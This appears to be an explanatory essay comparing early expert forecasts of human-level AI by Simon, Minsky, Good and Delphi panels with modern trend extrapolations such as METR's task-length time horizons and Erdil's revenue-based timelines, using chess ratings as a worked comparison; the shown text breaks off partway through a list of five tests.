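# Measured trends and expert intuition in AI forecasting, from the 1960s to 2026

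## What did AI forecasters of the 1960s and the 2020s each do?

AI forecasting means estimating when computers will reach a given level of ability, most often the ability to do nearly all the work that people do. Researchers have published such estimates since the field began in the 1950s. Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and some other founders of the field expected machines of roughly human ability within a few decades, but such machines did not appear in that time. Many forecasters of the 2020s instead use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the length of task a model can finish, and extending it into the future. Governments and companies already act on the results, although Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider the methods immature in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario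 Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND.

AI systems have changed a great deal in three years. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that GPT-4, a leading model of early 2023, could finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November 2026 models were still improving exponentially on some work that a computer can check but were weaker on work that calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met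 the standard for an employee.

Forecasters usually try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, but they define it differently. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many different fields, at least as well as people do. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, uses a stricter definition. It requires a machine to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Such differences in definition can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses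 to put the machines to use.

To track progress in what models can do, testers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Leading benchmarks often last less than two years before models score close to the maximum, after which the benchmark can't separate a good model from a better one. Forecasters mostly plot frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time of their release. They also plot an input to these models, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model.

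### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser (2016), in a companion study of early AI forecasts, traces the sentence to 1960, while later lists such as AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* take it from Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and no such machine existed in either year.

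The sentence comes from a passage about jobs, in which Simon expected people and machines to divide work by comparative advantage. Machines would take the tasks where their lead over people was greatest, and people would keep the tasks where it was smallest. His examples of work for people were driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving without a set procedure, and some services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser concludes from this context that Simon may not have had anything like human-level AI in mind. But the passage is also consistent with Simon meaning "any work" literally. People can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs, so Simon could have expected people to keep driving bulldozers even if machines could do it better.

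The forecast consists of a capability and a date. Simon presents the technical claim as the conclusion of an earlier argument and calls the work behind the predictions about jobs "armchair analysis". The passage contains no quantity that a reader could have looked up in 1970 to see whether machines were halfway to that capability.

### METR's month-long task

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, based their forecast on the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI completes with a given probability, here 50%. Across twelve frontier models released between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, both OpenAI models. On the fitted trend, it doubles every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

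To get a date from a trend line, a forecaster also needs a threshold, the measured level at which the forecast event counts as having happened. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, the working hours in a month, for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI which outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would also surpass them at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees need about a month to learn enough about a company's business to be useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might pick up that knowledge as they do. Both reasons concern what a month of work can accomplish, and nothing in the data makes 167 hours a better threshold than a working week or a working year.

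Kwa and colleagues' central date for crossing the threshold was mid-2029. The range starts in mid-2028 and ends in mid-2031 according to the paper's introduction, or in mid-2030 according to its discussion. The event is much narrower than Simon's, since it concerns software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they say explicitly that they are not forecasting AGI.

### Reading a logarithmic plot

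Exponential growth means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is the stretch in which that factor is two. To turn a doubling time of *d* months into growth per year, divide 12 by *d* and raise 2 to the result:

yearly growth factor = 2^(12/*d*)

A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows by 2^1.71 a year, or about 3.3-fold. One that doubles every 3.6 months grows by 2^3.33, or about 10-fold. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a change of a few months in the one makes a large difference to the other after two or three years:

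| Time elapsed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2 years | 11 | 102 |
| 3 years | 35 | 1,024 |

On an ordinary graph tall enough to show 1,024, the entire slower series lies near the bottom. A logarithmic plot solves this by making equal steps up the vertical axis multiply the value by equal amounts, so the gridlines for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced and exponential growth appears as a straight line. The faster series in the table climbs one gridline a year and the slower one about half a gridline. The doubling time is the number of months the line takes to rise tenfold divided by 3.3, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings.

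The same arithmetic reproduces METR's forecast. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of the best model of March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes. A working month is 200 times as long, or 7.6 doublings. These would take about four and a half years at seven months each, reaching one month in the summer of 2029, or a little over two years at 3.6 months each, reaching it in mid-2027. Kwa and colleagues wrote that one-month AI could come in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

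Errors in the level of the line affect the forecast less than errors in its slope. If time horizons double every seven months but every measurement is ten times too high, the true line crosses the threshold 23 months later. Changing the threshold similarly shifts the date. Using a 40-hour week instead of a month makes it 14 months earlier, and using a 2,000-hour year makes it 25 months later.

All of this assumes that the line stays straight. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking and the line on a logarithmic plot bends upwards. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so that the doublings last 7, 6.3, 5.7 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 70 months, at which point the formula gives infinity. Steady seven-month doublings over the same period would give a factor of about 1,000.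 For most quantities, an infinite value only shows that the formula has stopped applying, but Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that could finish a task of any length would have an infinite time horizon.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In the most common kind, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If a quantity starts out doubling every 7 months, its pace slows to one doubling every 7.8 months at a tenth of the ceiling, a difference that noisy data can easily hide. At half the ceiling, the pace is one doubling every 14 months. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to time horizons. The data show no slowing yet, and with only the early part of the curve, small differences in the measurements would produce very different estimates of the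 ceiling. That is a fair reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't establish whether one exists.

### Difference in kind or in presentation

Forecasters who take the inside view work from the details of the case at hand, while those who take the outside view work from the results of similar cases, called the reference class. To estimate how long a bridge will take to finish, an engineer could add up the weeks needed for the parts still to build, which is the inside view, or look up how long forty similar bridges took, which is the outside view. Simon's forecast looks like an inside view, drawn from a sense of what programs could do and what remained. A fitted line is harder to classify because it rests on past results, as the outside view does, but those results come from one unfinished series rather than a set of finished cases.

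Does METR's forecast, then, differ in kind from Simon's, or is it the same sort of judgement with a graph attached?

One reason to see the measured forecast as different in kind from expert opinion is that its date depends on its stated inputs. Anyone who disputes the seven-month doubling time can substitute another number and get a different date. Expert opinion often doesn't work this way. Muehlhauser reports conversations in which other forecasters seemed to change their minds about part of the argument but kept roughly the same overall date, which suggests that the date had never depended on that part. Readers can also check a trend line early. A seven-month doubling time implies a particular value for next year, so a miss would be visible long before 2029. Simon did make some nearer-term predictions, including one in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years,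 but forecasters could not tell from its failure how far to move the date for everything else.

Forecasters who extrapolate trends still choose the data series, the starting year, the shape of the curve and the threshold. The narrow range around 2029 also doesn't account for whether the trend will change or whether the test tasks resemble real work, and Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to these two questions. Forecasters can't answer either question from the fitted line, so they have to use judgement to allow for them. Muehlhauser found the same in older extrapolations of computer hardware, where every allowance for the difficulty of writing the software seemed to come from the forecaster's intuition.

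If measured forecasts differ in kind from expert judgement, they should prove more accurate once their dates arrive. Few AGI forecasts can be scored so far. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its methods.

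## On what grounds did Simon and Minsky set their dates?

How much the failure of the early forecasts counts against later ones depends on how Simon, Minsky and their colleagues arrived at their dates.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, a colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and a journal published it as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that within the same ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer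 programs or of statements about such programs.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage that leads up to the predictions. Simon based them on existing programs and the speed of research. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and another found proofs in logic. A manufacturer's computer designed small electric motors. Others played checkers fairly well or knew the rudiments of chess, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few", and he gave no figure for the speed of research.

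Each prediction extended something a program could already do to the highest level of its field. A program that could play basic chess would become a champion, and one that could prove known theorems would prove important new ones. The psychology prediction also built on existing work, since Simon and Newell were using their logic program to predict how people solve the same problems.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the prediction and with vastly more powerful computers. As for theorems, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), examined a claim that a geometry program had discovered a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. The theorem was that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Pappus already knew the proof around AD 300. The predictions about music and psychology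 are harder to score because the result depends on which critics and theories one counts.

### From working programs to a date

Simon and Newell did not set out their whole argument in one place, but their writings support a reconstruction along these lines:

1. Computers have solved problems that people need intelligence to solve.
2. Human thinking is the same kind of process as the one these programs carry out.
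3. Harder problems need more of the same processes and no unknown new ones.
4. Researchers are making rapid progress in writing such programs.
5. Computers will therefore soon be able to do whatever the human mind can do.

The main evidence that computers could solve such problems was the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. One of its proofs was more elegant than theirs, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*. The General Problem Solver followed two years later. It compared its current position with its goal, looked for steps that would reduce the difference, and solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. Both programs relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow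 a search without guaranteeing a solution. But as Dreyfus points out, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program without heuristics that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes. A machine could therefore prove these theorems without solving them as a person would.

The claim that human thinking is the same kind of process rested on the idea that minds and computers are both systems that manipulate symbols. By 1955, Dreyfus and Dreyfus write, Newell and Simon had concluded that the strings of bits in a computer could stand for features of the real world as well as for numbers. To test this idea, Newell and Simon asked a person to think aloud while solving a logic problem and compared the transcript with the steps of the General Problem Solver. They reported that the program explained the person's behaviour with five exceptions. In one, the person went back and corrected an earlier step,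 and nothing in the program corresponded to that. Newell and Simon treated the exceptions as details for a later version, while Dreyfus took them as signs that people also think in some other way.

The argument depends most on the premise that harder problems need no new processes, because that premise reduces the rest of AI to writing more programs. Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which have a numerical goal and a known method of solution, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy. They admitted that most important decisions were ill-structured, but said they now had the elements of a theory of how people solve such problems. Simon (1973) still argued that there was no real boundary between the two kinds, and no reason to think that ill-structured problems needed unknown types of process.

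Even if all of this were true, it would show only that computers could eventually do what people do. The date depends on the pace of research. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give computers the extra problem-solving power they needed. But they were extrapolating from a handful of successes over about two years, and they had no unit for measuring how much programs had improved or how much more they needed to improve. Chess ratings would later provide one for chess.

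Early computer chess offered little to extrapolate from. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board. In 1957 a program for an IBM computer played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon described their program in 1958, while they were still debugging it. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves, and according to Dreyfus it had not improved by 1965.

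Simon extended a measured series when he had one. His 1965 book on automation, which later lists cite as the source of the "any work" forecast, also projected family incomes. Simon (1966) defended the projections in a letter, giving an average of $14,000 for 1986 and $28,000 for 2006. *Automation Anxiety* (Technology Job Is No Excuse, 2013) reports that Robert Heilbroner, who had reviewed the book, continued the same curve to $224,000 a century ahead and suggested that people would stop wanting more long before then. Heilbroner could make this objection because the income forecast, unlike the one about machines, had a growth rate.

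### Minsky's generation

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was less specific about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". At a panel discussion that year, he came close to giving a rate of progress. He said that in two years the IBM 704 computer had gone on to problems an order of magnitude more difficult. An order of magnitude normally means a factor of ten, but Minsky did not explain how to measure difficulty. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who was sceptical, asked how long they would have to wait for the things Minsky was willing to bet on.

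Six years later, Minsky (1967) predicted in *Computation*, a textbook on the theory of computing, that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Muehlhauser, who traced the passage to the book's second page, also quotes Minsky's grounds, which were that machines already played games and learned to play them, handled abstract, non-numerical mathematical problems, and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. Like Simon and Newell before him, Minsky reasoned from a list of beginnings to the whole of intelligence. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the forecast fell due in the 1990s. By 1982, according to American Heritage (2001), Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

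The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted him as expecting a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would reach genius level. Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more realistic.

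Minsky denied saying it, and there are good reasons to believe him. Muehlhauser found histories of the field which report that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and Minsky later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project in the article, said that Darrach wrote about seeing demonstrations that never took place. The article also misspells the robot's name, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Even Darrach's reporting fits badly with a date in the 1970s. The robot understood about 100 words of English, and Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, written for the US defence research agency, named the use of many different kinds of knowledge in one system as the field's most important problem.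 The 1967 textbook is much better evidence of what Minsky expected.

### The first-step objection

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had watched the same optimism rise and fall in machine translation. Researchers solved many problems in their first year and came to feel that a working system was close. In a review that Dreyfus quotes, Bar-Hillel explained that these had been the simplest problems, and that the few remaining ones were "very hard indeed". If researchers solve the easy problems first, the number they have solved is a poor guide to how much work is left. Bar-Hillel called the mistake of relying on it the first-step fallacy.

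Dreyfus applied the objection to AI as a whole. RAND had hired him as a consultant to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon and, according to Brey (2001), released his report over their objections. Dreyfus found early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving and translation. Some shorter-term forecasts had already failed, including one by Herbert Gelernter, who built the geometry program. He wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later.

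The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. He was disputing the premise that harder problems need no new processes. If intelligent tasks lie on a continuum, every success shortens the remaining distance, but if some tasks need a new process, even steady improvement in the old method won't reach the goal. A forecaster who looks only at the successes can't tell which is the case.

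This is a strong objection to the dates, but it doesn't show that the goal is distant or unreachable. To show that, Dreyfus also had to argue that people rely on kinds of thinking no digital computer can reproduce, such as a vague awareness of the whole chessboard or a tolerance for ambiguity. This argument has held up much less well. Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world chess champion. Bar-Hillel had claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen", but language models now routinely handle such sentences. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more charitably. He thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the 1960s, and he judges Dreyfus's criticism of those techniques largely correct.

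Recognizing the fallacy didn't make anyone good at predicting dates, either. In 1959 Bar-Hillel cited five years as the best estimate of how long it would take to develop a machine that could reliably read many kinds of printed pages. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger, another translation researcher, expected such machines to handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typing, for the foreseeable future.

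### The case for Simon

Simon said openly that his examples were few. He had little else to go on in 1957, because there was no series of measurements to extend and no completed attempt to build an intelligent machine that could show him how long the work might take. He still made predictions that others could check. His critics could hold him to 1967, whereas Minsky's "a generation" set no exact date.

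Simon was also right that computers could reach the level of chess he predicted, but it took them four times as long as he expected. An argument that computers can do something does not imply a date, so the missed date is weak evidence against the argument.

Forecasters had a respectable reason to lean towards early dates. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that people tend to extrapolate in a straight line while science and technology grow exponentially, which makes most prophecies too conservative. He added that forecasters who work from past trends also miss sudden changes, predicting faster trains instead of aeroplanes. Muehlhauser notes that much of the research showing how poorly experts forecast came decades later.

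The forecasts changed little in response to results, which is harder to defend. Dreyfus complains that Newell, Shaw and Simon kept silent while their chess program was losing, and that Simon then announced a program for highly creative endgames. These endgames had to consist of continuous checks, which greatly reduces the number of moves to consider. Dreyfus was a hostile critic, but the chess program's difficulties should have led to later dates.

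### Dates from a panel and from a lizard

Other forecasters of the 1960s used different methods. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, accepted that forecasts ten to fifty years ahead would have to rely on intuition and tried to collect it systematically. They used RAND's Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, to avoid the pressures of face-to-face debate. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 responded, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered subjects from automation to war and answered four rounds of questions, spaced about two months apart. For each development, panellists estimated the year by which it had an even chance of happening, and those whose estimates were far from the majority's had to give reasons.

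The automation panel estimated when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. In order of median date, this came eighteenth of 25 developments, after household robots and before automated highways.

The answers generally drew closer together from round to round, but that did not necessarily make them more accurate. On the science panel, the median date for widespread use of drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 in successive rounds. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question in the meantime, and they could not say how much of the change came from the wording. A median that moves 67 years within months is a poor guide to when something will happen. The population panel had a measured series but overruled it, expecting much slower growth than if the past curve had continued.

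I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptographer, gave dates with margins of error. In 1962 he argued that evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from there to a baby would mostly take more money. Good put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion. Unlike Simon's list of programs, this argument addresses how much work remained. But Good assumed that what took evolution longest would also be hardest for engineers, and he offered the resulting date only as a guess.

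The events he dated differ slightly, from "a really useful artificial brain" in 1959 to an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every human intellectual activity, in 1965 and 1970:

| Year of forecast | Good's date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | More likely than not before the end of the century | Up to 35 |
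| 1970 | About 1994, give or take 10 years | 14 to 34 |

Between 1959 and 1970, Good made the central date of his forecasts about 15 years later. Only 11 years had passed, so by his estimate the machine was about four years further away in 1970 than in 1959.

### How typical the optimism was

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many well-known predictions to their original sources. He concluded that hype about AI was at its peak from 1956 to 1973. But later writers often exaggerate the best-known forecasts, and the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. If so, lists of failed predictions overstate how wrong the field was as a whole.

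Several prominent people were more cautious. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He wrote that this would leave about 15 years in which people and computers worked best as partners, although the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question in the 1960s, he might have believed Simon and Minsky after fewer than 15 hours, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that it is hard to keep hindsight out of such a guess.

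The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972, when the hype was almost over. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% answered within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022.

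## Is extrapolating a trend different from reasoning from the inside view?

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from research on how people plan projects. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After a year, they had an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

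Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed the inside view for over-optimistic forecasts of this sort. They defined the outside view as relying on "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar". Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned this into a three-step procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The outside view therefore requires completed projects. A railway planner, for example, can start from the 45% average error in cost forecasts for earlier rail projects.

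Kahneman's team had extrapolated a trend. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that they knew how many chapters they planned and how long the first two had taken. He calls extrapolating from this a mistake, because the first chapters were easier than the rest, the team's commitment was probably at its peak, and nobody could foresee the divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies that would delay the work. Extrapolating from the easy chapters is the same mistake as Bar-Hillel's first-step fallacy.

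A curve fitted to many years of measurements may already include some past delays, which makes it somewhat different from a writing pace taken from two chapters. But it still describes only one unfinished case. To take the outside view of a trend line, a forecaster would need a collection of earlier trend lines and a record of how long each one held, with each completed extrapolation counting as one case.

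### Which cases count as similar

AI forecasters use "inside view" and "outside view" more loosely. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, listed what people had meant by the terms in hundreds of conversations. Trend extrapolation is on the outside-view list, but it is also on the inside-view list for cases where the forecaster argues that this particular trend is the right one to extend. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and worried that the other uses benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He proposed dropping both terms and naming the method instead.

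One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a helpful distinction. Another reader kept the terms but used them for a broader contrast between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. By that standard, METR's forecast contains both an outside view, the seven-month doubling time, and an inside view, its reasons for choosing a one-month threshold.

When an event is new, people can disagree about which reference class it belongs to. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky compares three classes for self-improving AI. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and concluded that the next economy would double every one to two weeks. Another writer grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky himself would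 group it with the origin of life and the start of human design, which suggests that business-as-usual forecasts will look far too cautious. He calls this "reference class tennis", because each side can pick the class that supports its conclusion.

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view where the new case resembles past cases as closely as those cases resemble each other. For example, students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished it one day early, as they usually had before. Hanson replied that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the important question is how well grounded a forecaster's categories are.

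The points on a trend line come closer to Yudkowsky's standard than Hanson's four transitions do, as long as the same process produces them all. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Weak Inside View* (2008) that he would not have bet against someone who extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, from 2008 to 2015, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligent AI. He argued that human engineers had produced the trend, and that designers who thought a million times faster should produce a different one. A commenter replied that computers already helped to design chips, and that each generation needed more of this help just to keep the doubling time steady. The commenter added that people who had bet against the graph had mostly regretted it.

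Yudkowsky's alternative is to reason about causes and accept vague conclusions. Another commenter pointed out that a prediction without a date can never turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he could not produce a date he didn't have.

### Four choices behind every line

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025), then at Epoch AI, is open about the four choices behind a trend forecast (the quantity, years, curve and threshold). He argues that people who expect AGI within a few years are extrapolating from a sense of how impressive AI has become, and asks which trend they mean. No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, and extrapolating labour's share of the US economy would imply a century or more.

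Erdil chooses NVIDIA's revenue as the quantity. NVIDIA makes most of the chips for AI and publishes accounts every quarter. To set the threshold, Erdil estimates the world's total wages for jobs that people can do from home. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of output, and these jobs account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The country produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

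The forecast date then depends on which years of data are used and which curve is fitted to them. Steady exponential growth would bring NVIDIA's revenue to $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil considers the linear projection far too pessimistic and picks a curve in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. The median forecast is about 20 years, with a 30% chance of full automation of remote work within ten.

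A simplified version shows how much the curve matters. Suppose that revenue has to double seven times and that the first doubling takes one year:

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (straight line) | 127 years |

Erdil writes that the exact figure of 30% isn't essential, because any slowdown would give a forecast of several decades. The table doesn't support that, since a 10% fall adds only three years. The evidence for a large fall comes mostly from a reference class with one member, the revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation.

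The threshold also matters more on a slowing curve. If AI did the same work for a quarter of the wages, full automation would arrive at $5 trillion, two doublings sooner. That moves the date forward by two years on the exponential curve but by more than 14 years on the 30% curve, where the last doublings take longest.

In the same spring, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated task length instead of revenue and forecast that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks by 2029. The two forecasts are compatible, because software that can do a month's programming might still be unable to do most office jobs. The two camps disagree about whether such software would quickly lead to AI that can do those jobs too, and neither revenue nor task length can settle this. Erdil doubts it would, because research jobs are messier than coding tests and because AI research needs computing power for experiments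 as well as ideas. These are inside-view arguments, and Erdil calls them "not very strong".

### A chess champion, forecast both ways

Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion by 1967 allows a fairer comparison, because chess has both a scale and a finished result. A chess rating summarises a player's results against other rated players. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the expected share of the points is:

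expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means scoring about 76%.

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) gives the main milestones in computer chess ratings. MacHack-6 reached about 1500, the level of an average tournament player, around 1966. Other programs passed 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983, and Hsu and colleagues' own machine, Deep Thought, had a rating of 2552 in 1990. Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) gives a rating of 800 for 1956. Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat in 1997, had a highest rating of 2851, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*.

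A straight line through two of these points, extended to 2850, gives the following dates:

| Line drawn in | Starting point | Points gained per year | Date of reaching 2850 | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 800 in 1956 | 70 | 1985 | 12 years early |
| 1979 | 1500 in 1966 | 38 | 2001 | 4 years late |
| 1983 | 1500 in 1966 | 41 | 1999 | 2 years late |
| 1990 | 1500 in 1966 | 44 | 1997 | None |

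Simon's prediction was 30 years early. All four trend lines come closer, but he couldn't have drawn any of them in 1957, because chess programs had no ratings then. The line from 1966 also gives too early a date, though by less, because early programs improved faster than later ones. The later lines are much more accurate, but partly because of hindsight. A forecaster in 1979 could not have known how high Kasparov's rating would go, and each 100 points taken off the threshold makes the predicted date two or three years earlier.

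Experts who relied on their sense of the field erred in both directions. In 1973 David Levy, a chess master who bet against computers, wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, as quoted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. By 1989 Hans Berliner, a leading designer of chess machines, expected computers to outplay the champion within four years, according to Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989). Hsu and colleagues hoped that a machine due in 1992 would beat the champion, because it would search a thousand times faster than Deep Thought. Extrapolating their own ratings by year gives 1997, the correct date. But pooled opinion also did well, with a median answer of about 2000 in a poll at the 1989 computer chess championship.

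Programmers understood why chess ratings rose steadily. Hsu and colleagues report that looking ahead one more move, counting each player's move separately, added about 200 points and, with efficient pruning, required examining about six times as many positions. Ratings therefore rise linearly when computing speed grows exponentially. To gain 44 points a year from speed alone, machines would have to get twice as fast about every 21 months. Moravec reports that the number of move sequences machines could explore grew ten-millionfold over about forty years, which is also a doubling every 21 months. Ten million is roughly six to the ninth power, so this growth should have added 1,800 points, and ratings rose by about 1,900. The close match is partly luck, because better ideas also raised ratings.

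Even in chess, the date when programs surpassed the best human depends on the data series. AI Impacts found that a program first passed the highest human rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list in 2006, nine years after Kasparov's defeat. Winning a match doesn't establish a higher rating, and Levy (1997), in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, put Deep Blue among the world's top four players without placing it first. Both 1997 and 2006 are defensible dates, and both are at least 30 years after 1967.

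### Five tests of a difference in kind

Calling a forecast an inside or an outside view doesn't settle whether it is more than judgement with a graph attached. Five more specific questions help, and a forecast can pass some of them and fail others:

1. Is there a public series? Anyone can fit different years or another curve to NVIDIA's accounts, but not to Simon's impression of the speed of research.

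2. Does the estimate of error come from data? The range of 18 to 30 months in Kahneman's team showed only how far its members agreed. A statistical interval around a fitted line is better, but it usually assumes that the curve keeps its shape. The most useful evidence is how far earlier extrapolations of the same kind missed.

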